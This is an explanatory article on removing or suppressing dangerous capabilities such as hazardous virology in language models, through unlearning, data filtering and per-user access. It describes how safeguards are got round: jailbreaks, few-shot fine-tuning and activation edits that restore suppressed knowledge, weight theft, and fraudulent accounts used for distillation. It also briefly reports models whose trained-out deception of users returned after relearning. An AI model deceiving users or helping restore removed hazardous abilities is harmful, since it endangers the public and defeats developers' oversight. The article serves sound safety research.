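# Removing capabilities from AI models for some users and not others

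## What it means to remove a capability for some users

Developers of large AI models sometimes want a model to have an ability for some users but not others. Virology is the usual example. Suppose a vetted biosecurity laboratory and an anonymous user both ask the same model what makes a virus spread more easily. The laboratory wants the answer for vaccine work. The anonymous user could be a student or could be planning to build a pathogen, and the question looks the same either way. If the developer blocks the answer for everyone, the laboratory loses a useful tool, but allowing it would also help the rare person who means harm.

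The vetted laboratory is an example from Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on research the AI company did with the firm AE Studio. "Dual-use" knowledge is knowledge that can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic's present safeguards leave that knowledge in the model. The company trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and it runs classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who finds a wording that gets past both (a jailbreak) can reach the knowledge. Changing what the model knows would close that route, at least in principle.

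### Weights, training and distillation

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan for a long calculation, and weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the calculation produces. The model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The model learns virology from papers and textbooks in that text. The developer doesn't choose which weights store this knowledge, and it ends up spread across many that are also used for chemistry or grammar.

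Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data. It can add a skill or teach the model to refuse, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. RAND (2024), the policy research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Data filtering, or leaving material on a subject out of the training data, produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Using it to give laboratories one model and the public another would require a second pretraining run, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

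Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Here, "distiller" means someone who distills a model without its owner's permission.

### Removal and suppression

Capability removal means changing a model so that it lacks an ability and restoring that ability takes almost as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression means making a model stop showing an ability that its weights still contain.

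An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't use it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows no virology scores about 25 per cent. So does a model that knows a great deal of virology but has learned to answer at random, and so does one whose internal calculations turn to noise whenever a virological term appears. The score measures only how the model answers when asked in the usual way, so it doesn't show what a few hours of fine-tuning would bring back.

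Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal strictly. Their definition applies to facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ is the model's original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after the removal procedure, then the procedure has removed the fact if and only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. This means that if the true answer had been 1949, the final weights would have looked no different, apart from the random variation in any training run.

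Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so the researchers built a practical test around it. They took a set of independent facts, applied unlearning (further training intended to make a finished model lose a subject) to all of them, and then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts while holding back the other 157. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model the held-back facts, so if it now answered those correctly, the knowledge had still been in the weights. For facts from pretraining, each of the three methods they tried on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, left at least 88 per cent of the accuracy recoverable. The percentage compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same fine-tuning. Guessing alone would keep it well above zero but far below 88.

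This is good evidence about facts but weaker evidence about skills because, as Deeb and Roger point out, an ability such as coding doesn't divide into independent pieces, so their test can't cover it. Much of what makes a virologist dangerous is presumably that kind of skill. The more common check is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the model on the removed subject and records how quickly the ability returns. This works for skills too, but it needs a baseline. If virology comes back after 200 training steps, that number means little unless we know how many steps a model that never knew any virology would need. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, used as its baseline a model retrained from the start without the unwanted images. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models relearned less than the retrained one, but with one type of model trained on celebrity faces, the missing attribute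 came back more readily than it should have.

Later work on language models mostly supports the pessimistic reading. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models with nearly identical scores on the forgotten subject differ in how much of it returns after the same attack, so the score alone does not show how deep the change went. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a model edited to suppress a memorised secret needed one training step to recover it, while the unedited model needed two. Models with other edits needed two or three. These differences are too small to rank the edits, but none of the edits gave any real protection. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families of unlearning methods and concludes that none achieves true forgetting, meaning a result equivalent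 to retraining without the data.

However, Deeb and Roger concede that safety might only require making knowledge hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. Whether such suppression is enough depends on who is trying to reach the knowledge and what resources they have.

### Which abilities go, and which users lose them

"Selective" has two meanings in this field. The first is removing some capabilities and keeping others, such as removing advanced virology from a model while keeping general biology. Researchers measure this with two sets of data or test questions. The model should get worse on the forget set and stay as good as before on the retain set.

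The choice of retain set affects what damage a test can detect. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested twelve unlearning methods with two retain sets instead of one. The forget set was a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. The neighbouring retain set held ordinary exam questions in virology, college biology and computer security, and the general one covered unrelated subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals on hazardous text, cut accuracy by 48.4 per cent of its original value on the forget set and by 27.9 per cent on the neighbouring subjects, while the model's fluency on general text did not change. A developer who checked only general text would have missed this damage, which would have affected biology students and security staff.

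Four of the twelve methods brought the forget score down to the level of guessing, but only by ruining the model. Accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell by 57 to 59 per cent, and the models became at least a hundred times worse, by the standard measure, at predicting general text. Under a fixed budget of retraining, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points on the forget set, whereas three of the ruined models regained about one point or less. Those three had collapsed and could hardly relearn anything, so a relearning test on its own would make the removal look durable.

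The other meaning is selectivity between users, which is how far a method weakens the model for its intended targets while leaving it unchanged for everyone else. Two error rates measure this: the share of targets the method misses and the share of legitimate users it wrongly restricts. Errors of the second kind are called false positives, meaning legitimate users or requests that the system treats as targets.

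A low false-positive rate can still affect many people when targets are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 19,000 distillers' accounts and 99,800 honest customers' accounts, so more than four in five of the accounts it restricts would belong to honest customers.

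A method can be selective between capabilities but not between users, or the other way round. If a procedure removed dangerous virology and nothing else, but the developer applied it to the only copy of the model, the biosecurity laboratory would lose the ability along with everyone else. A vetting process might separate laboratories from the public without error and still leave the public with a model that had lost a quarter of its ordinary biology.

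### Misuse, theft and what a thief holds

Developers restrict capabilities to prevent misuse or to prevent theft of the model. To prevent misuse, such as help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, they normally make the restricted version the default and give the full version to authorised users, whom they have approved for the capability. To prevent theft, they give nearly everyone the full version and try to weaken it for the few users who are copying it. The two purposes overlap because a copy may have none of the original's safeguards against misuse.

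A model can be stolen by copying it through its outputs or by taking its weights. The first method is large-scale distillation, which involves querying a model millions of times to build a training set, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, US agencies were naming six Chinese companies and citing billions of tokens taken since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

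Despite that volume, a distiller holds only prompts and replies, with no weights to inspect or fine-tune. The copy also tends to be worse than the original. A White House memo, as summarised in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), described copies that fall short of the full capabilities of US models and that their makers can strip of security measures. A developer can hope to gain some protection against distillers by changing the text that leaves its servers, and suppression may be enough, since a student model can't learn from answers that the teacher model never gives. But a distiller looks like a customer. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The company said it wanted countermeasures that would not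 degrade the service for legitimate customers, but it gave no false-positive rate.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, because the account checks, classifiers and systems that alter outputs run on the developer's servers. The thief can also fine-tune the model to restore capabilities the developer suppressed. According to RAND, running the model requires only two things besides the weights. These are the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same.

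Shankar and colleagues similarly sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, a grey-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or the unlearning procedure, and a white-box attacker has full access. They judge suppression enough to stop casual black-box attempts, but not a determined attacker who searches systematically for a jailbreak. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, because attackers of every kind want that knowledge. That is the right standard for weights that might leak or that the developer plans to publish. It seems too strict as a general rule for a model that stays on guarded servers, where making access slow and conspicuous already gives some protection.

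### Where a method can tell users apart

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) divides methods of "capability control" into three layers. Data-layer methods shape what the model trains on. They can prevent an ability from forming, but only if the developer finds almost every document that would produce it, and even then the model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless facts. Learning-layer methods, such as refusal training and unlearning, change the model's weights or internal signals, but fine-tuning can often reverse these changes. System-layer methods add instructions, filters and monitors around the finished model. By design, they only suppress the ability, and they no longer apply once someone other than the developer runs the weights.

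Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits that apply to everybody. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be prohibited in every context, even for the biosecurity laboratory. Their layers are still useful for organizing methods that treat users differently, because each layer has points where a method can distinguish between users.

| Where the line falls | Layer | What the restricted user gets | What a thief who takes the weights gets |
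|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data | A separate model that never saw the subject | The ability, unless the stolen model is the filtered one |
| A module, such as Anthropic's gradient-routed modules | Learning | The same model without the part that holds the subject | The ability, if the stolen copy includes the module |
| Configuration of the weights | Learning | The same model with some weights changed or withheld | The ability, if the thief takes the complete set |
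| A password or key | Learning | The same weights, still locked | The locked ability, and unlimited attempts to open it |
| Outputs | System | Answers in an altered form | The full model |
| The account | System | Refusals, limits, or a fallback, meaning an answer from a weaker model | The full model |

Treating one more group of users differently requires a whole training run for the method in the top row of the table, but very little extra work for the one in the bottom row. Methods nearer the top generally protect better against someone who steals the model's weights.

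None of these methods can verify who a user is. A module or a password only enforces an earlier decision about the user, usually made when the account was opened. Even if a developer removed virology perfectly for the public, an impostor who passed the vetting would still have access to it. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes.

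## Removing a capability from a finished model

When a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer can try unlearning, which costs far less than repeating pretraining without the offending text. Like all training, unlearning needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the developer wants. Most methods add two losses together:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

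Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. If λ is too small, the model loses much more than its virology capability, and if λ is too large, the model keeps that capability.

The simplest forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. That loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It rises from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it has no upper limit. The reversed loss can therefore keep falling without limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped answering correctly. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as unstable and broadly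 damaging. Many newer methods set a more definite target for the forget set.

### A public test of hazardous knowledge

To compare methods, researchers needed a test of dangerous knowledge that would not itself help anyone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Subject experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or is a component of dangerous knowledge, and they removed anything sensitive in its own right.

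Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The usual scoring method takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model can't lower its score by refusing to answer. A score a little above 25 per cent may not reflect any knowledge of biology, because models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) prepared a reduced set of the biology questions to limit these shortcuts.

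Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP scores reflect knowledge of more hazardous facts, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

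For the retain side, most studies use MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that also has four options per question.

### RMU: disturbing the model's internal signals

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers for each token and outputs a new list. Later layers use these numbers, called activations, to produce an answer. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the model's activations on hazardous text.

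The developer starts by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. The version under edit then reads hazardous text, and training adjusts its weights so that the activations at one chosen layer move towards an arbitrary target. Alongside this it reads ordinary Wikipedia text, and training holds the activations close to those of the frozen copy. As a formula:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

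In this formula, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The edited model's activations are h, and the frozen copy's are h₀. The target is a random direction u multiplied by a size c, and α has the same role as λ. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. When the edited model then processes a passage on a topic such as pathogen engineering, the later layers receive activations unlike any they were trained on.

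Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe RMU as using a random direction, as do most other researchers. Li and colleagues first published the method as CUT, which used a less arbitrary direction. They gave the original model one prompt calling it a novice in a subject and another calling it an expert, subtracted the expert activations from the novice activations, and moved the model's activations in the direction of the difference.

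CUT lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3 to 30.9, cybersecurity from 45.8 to 29.2, and MMLU from 72.9 to 69.0.

Despite these averages, some neighbouring subjects lost a lot. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts from those fields to prevent this. But the model relearned the forgotten material when the retain text was too close to the forget set, so they used Wikipedia instead. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to disturbing activations regardless of what each one encodes, even though hazardous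 and harmless knowledge overlap in them.

### Erasure of Language Memory: using the model's own judgement

Gandikota and colleagues also compare a novice with an expert, but they do it with the model's outputs. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), relies on the fact that a language model can act as a classifier. If a passage becomes much more probable after a prefix saying that an expert in bioweapons wrote it, then the model in effect rates the passage as expert writing on bioweapons. ELM uses that rating to construct the outputs that the edited model should imitate:

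P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

P(x) is the original model's probability for the next token x, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that a technical term has probability 0.30 normally, 0.40 after the expert prefix and 0.05 after the novice one. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.40, or about 0.04. If a vaguer word has probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 in the same three cases, its new weight is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.05, or 0.40. The edit takes the vaguer word from a third as likely as the technical term to more than ten times as likely.

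Training then adjusts the model to match these target probabilities on the forget set and the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Smaller models also need a third loss term, the fluency term, which trains them on fluent replies generated from the target probabilities. When Gandikota and colleagues trained Zephyr without the retain term, its MMLU score fell to 23.6 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Without the fluency term, the model wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject.

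They compared ELM with RMU on several models. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
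| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 |

RMU and ELM perform about equally on Zephyr, the model for which Li and colleagues developed RMU. On the Llama models, ELM removes more and damages less, but ELM's own developers made the comparison and may have tuned RMU less carefully. ELM's advantage in fluency is less consistent. Its text on the erased subjects was much more natural than RMU's on Zephyr, but slightly less natural on Llama 3 8B and clearly less natural on the Instruct version. ELM's fluent text can also be nonsense. For example, the ELM version of Zephyr answered a question about two families of virus with the suggestion that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant". ELM also somewhat lowers scores in subjects close to the erased one.

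### SCALPEL: a small correction to the weights

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, start from the idea that an ability is spread thinly across a model's layers but takes up few dimensions in each. A layer stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. SCALPEL leaves each original matrix W₀ alone and adds a learned correction meant to cancel the ability:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

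A and B are narrow matrices, r is their width (the "rank") and α is a scaling factor. With r = 2, as in the main experiments, A and B together contain only 8,192 numbers when correcting a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which itself contains about 4.2 million. A correction this narrow can't change much, which should limit the damage to other abilities.

The forget term is log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer), and the aim is to bring it to zero, so that the model gives both answers the same probability. Simply minimising the term would push it below zero and make the model prefer the wrong answer, and a model that reliably picks wrong answers still has the knowledge. Other terms in the loss keep the correction small and sparse, with an effect near zero on general text.

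On Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on translation, 21 on common sense, 28 on moral reasoning, 20 on analogies and 43 on identifying who received an object in a sentence. The average score on 24 other tasks started at 0.50 and stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Across six models, the drop in common-sense accuracy ranged from 10 to 38 points.

SCALPEL does impressively little collateral damage, but the tests were small. Fu and colleagues built each task from 200 to 400 examples and kept a tenth for testing, so a 20-point drop means roughly four to eight questions. The effect of the choice of rank is also hard to predict. Rank 1 took 44 points off moral reasoning but only 3 off common sense. SCALPEL is a promising way to make an edit narrow, but there is no evidence yet that the edit lasts. It is mainly a tool for studying where abilities are located inside a model, and its main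 experiments include neither WMDP nor a relearning test.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In early 2024, tests suggested that removal might be permanent. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find leftover knowledge in their edited models' activations, but the classifiers did little better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500. ELM later passed similar tests, but none of these tests changed the model's weights.

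In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr on ten examples of material that unlearning was supposed to preserve. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9 to 61.6 per cent, against 64.4 for the original model. Ten such examples can't teach a model several hundred facts about pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a model that had only learned to refuse these questions from 27.9 to 57.0 per cent. By this test, RMU was no more durable than refusal training.

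They also restored the RMU model to 64.7 per cent by intervening in its activations, without changing any weights. This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning result, because the model had no further training from which it could have learned the answers.

Deeb and Roger, whose test on held-out facts recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy, also checked whether retraining on some facts could teach a model the others. They made up birthdays for made-up people, retrained a model that had never seen any of them on some of the birthdays, and tested it on the rest. It reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, so learning some of the facts did not teach it the others. They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and tried three methods of unlearning them. After two of the three, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the accuracy. Knowledge from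 a brief fine-tuning run seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so tests that use invented facts probably make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Later methods have resisted recovery only slightly better. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge in models edited by methods like RMU. Fine-tuning on hazardous biology also restored the cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Biology data doesn't teach cybersecurity, so the edit had most likely suppressed both subjects through a single mechanism. Unrelated samples restored nothing in these experiments. That seems to conflict with the result from Łucki and colleagues, but their ten examples may have been close enough to the erased subject to count as related.

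*BLADE* (2026) tests its new method on TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. On one version of the test, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the right authors while keeping everything else, and RMU scored 0.43. The method's score still fell after the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass through the forget set. Because that set contains the answers the model was meant to lose, the drop is little evidence of whether they were still in the weights. It does show that a near-perfect score before an attack does not predict the score afterwards.

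The same pattern appears with behaviour. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes models trained to stop deceiving users, with an extra loss term to resist relearning. In one model, QwQ, deception stayed at about 4 per cent after ten relearning examples but passed 80 per cent after twenty-five. In another, R1, it was only about 24 per cent after twenty-five. An attacker who can find ten examples can usually find twenty-five, so the extra term makes little practical difference for QwQ.

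Even a method that withstands relearning may fail in other ways. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns developers not to treat such a method as a complete guarantee, because its experiments don't cover jailbreaks or the return of removed knowledge when someone stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

### How fast would an ignorant model learn?

Inferring from fast recovery that knowledge was only suppressed requires a comparison with a model that never had it, since a model with good general biology might learn virology quickly too. Fine-tuning can also repair a model that unlearning had broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that this happened with Zephyr after sign-reversed training had broken the whole model. Relearning raised its score on the forget set by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised general accuracy from 26 to 55 per cent,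 so much of the apparent recovery was just the model starting to work again. However, most of the notable recoveries in the study came from models that had not collapsed.

Lee and colleagues tested the inference directly. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language far faster than the oracle learned it. They found the same result with arithmetic, using an oracle that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

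As a further control, they trained a model from random weights to copy the oracle. It also behaved like the oracle, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's slow pace. Both copies had the same training target, so the difference in learning speed must come from their starting weights. In these experiments, at least, fast recovery meant that the ability had survived.

The models were tiny and the test involved Korean rather than virology, but O'Brien and colleagues found something similar for biology in models with 6.9 billion weights. Models trained on data that left out the hazardous material resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, while several hundred steps or fewer undo the usual safeguards on finished models. Together with the results on unrelated and held-out data, these findings make a strong case that RMU and similar methods suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove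 it. The case is weaker for ELM and SCALPEL only because their developers did not focus on relearning.

A developer can make unlearning harder to reverse by distilling the unlearned model into a new model initialised with random weights. The new model learns to imitate the old one's behaviour, so it mostly doesn't acquire the ability that the old one suppresses. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and relearning slowed markedly each time.

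Training a new model from random weights costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old weights only in part:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights the noise replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much milder setting made relearning harder but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of text they used for the repair and expect large developers to do better, which is plausible but untested. Durable removal takes much more computing power than ordinary unlearning, whose main attraction was that it needed little.

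### Stopping a model from learning something later

When a model's weights are published, its developer may also want to block abilities the model has never had. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this preemptive unlearning in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Under their definition, a model passes if no attack in a specified class can raise its forbidden ability above one threshold while keeping its general usefulness above another. The definition also limits how much the defence itself can reduce the model's usefulness.

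Their argument concerns gradients. In each step of training, the gradient gives the direction and the amount by which every weight should change. For one small step, they show that

gain in forbidden ability ≤ η · K · ‖g_F‖ + a much smaller term

where η is the step size, K is a constant and g_F is the part of the gradient that affects the forbidden ability. Ordinary unlearning lowers the ability at the start but does nothing in particular to g_F. Two models can therefore give identical answers and still learn the forbidden subject at different speeds.

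The proposed defence, gradient sealing, makes g_F smaller. Many language models contain gates, which compute a number u and pass it through a curve called SiLU. During training, the gradient through a gate is multiplied by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so almost no gradient gets through a gate when u is very negative. The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text and notes which gates open further. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model with the usual forget and retain terms, plus a third term that pushes u in those gates below a negative threshold.

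On WMDP, the sealed Zephyr resisted fine-tuning much better than the undefended one, but only slightly better than Zephyr with plain RMU. After fine-tuning on hazardous biology text that the defender had not seen, the undefended model scored 65.4 per cent, the sealed one 34.1 and the RMU one 34.8. The gap between the last two is about nine questions out of the 1,273 biology questions in the version of WMDP that Łucki and colleagues used. Łucki and colleagues also got an RMU version of Zephyr back to 61.6 per cent with ten examples, so the attack here was probably too weak to show which methods are durable.

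The tests on invented authors, which were new to the models, are closer to the stated purpose. Sealing ranked first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons, but the benefit varied widely between models. One measure was the highest forbidden score an attacker could reach while keeping 90 per cent of the model's usefulness. With attack data that the defender had not seen, this score fell from 50.1 to 27.9 on Llama 3.2 1B, rose from 53.7 to 86.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, and barely changed from 98.5 on Qwen3.5-9B.

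Even when the defender had trained on exactly the text the attacker would use, the attacker eventually reached 96.1 on Qwen3.5-9B, although more slowly. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by only about a quarter on forbidden text, leaving them partly open, which may help explain the attacker's success. Preemptive unlearning is a sensible goal, but this version mostly just delays the attacker, and on some models it doesn't cause a delay.

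### The same edit for every user

All these methods produce one set of weights, so however precise the edit, a biosecurity laboratory loses whatever an anonymous user loses.

In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues proposed that developers serve the unlearned model to the general public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. The developer must then keep and run both versions, and choose which one each account can use.

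A low-rank edit such as SCALPEL's needs little extra storage. The developer can keep one full model and a small correction, and leave the correction out for approved users. But anyone who steals the files can also leave it out.

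## Keeping a capability out during training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a subject, such as virology, rather than make it unlearn the subject after training. In data filtering, the developer labels each training document as on the subject or not, removes those that are, and trains the model on the rest. If this works, the model has no hidden knowledge of the subject for fine-tuning to uncover, and anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model.

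Filtering the training data requires no change to how the model is trained, but labelling the data is difficult, mainly because there is so much of it. O'Brien and colleagues started with about 410 million web documents. The models they trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues began with a word search that took little computing power. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous or closely related biology, and kept 6,178 terms that were characteristic of those papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the collection, went straight into the training data. They then used a small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, to reject only those remaining documents that were actually about hazardous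 biology. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their "strong" filter removed every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage on more specialised text. Their "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it also applied the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Scores below are percentages, and guessing would score about 25 on each test.

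| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, easily guessed questions left out | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Always picking the longest option on WMDP scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all got 405 of the questions right when they saw only the options. A model that has to rate each answer separately can't compare the options, so it has to rely mostly on its knowledge of biology. On that version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher scores on the other two versions probably come partly from test-taking skill.

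Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the low scores either. The researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the word search flagged, and both gained only about two points on hazardous biology.

The attack fine-tuned the models on two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 hazardous-biology papers, about 305 million tokens in total, which took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted the attack for much longer than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

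Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models read in pretraining, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect a lack of good training text to limit attackers more than a lack of computing power, and they note that WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost may overstate the obstacle, because the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and an attacker with some expertise could probably assemble a similar collection for less.

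### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such papers by itself.

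Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly kept them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that an attacker with a search tool could read the papers directly. That is true for single facts, but less reassuring if the attacker needs help understanding and combining what the papers report.

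This weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The biosecurity laboratory would get its answers without the developer having to pretrain a second model. But the researchers designed their questions to be answerable by a non-expert from the abstract, so the test doesn't show that a database would serve a virologist as well as a model trained on the literature.

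### When the labels are wrong

A filter can miss hazardous documents, which can teach the model the capability, or drop harmless ones, which removes related knowledge. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, their word search caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The test contained many ordinary biology papers, which are the hardest to distinguish from hazardous documents. Even so, the list of terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and the strong filter would drop any page that mentioned both. In the main stage, that filter removed about 35 million documents.

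Labelling whole documents is also crude. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short French phrases in English documents. Dropping every document containing a few words of French would have discarded a lot of useful English text.

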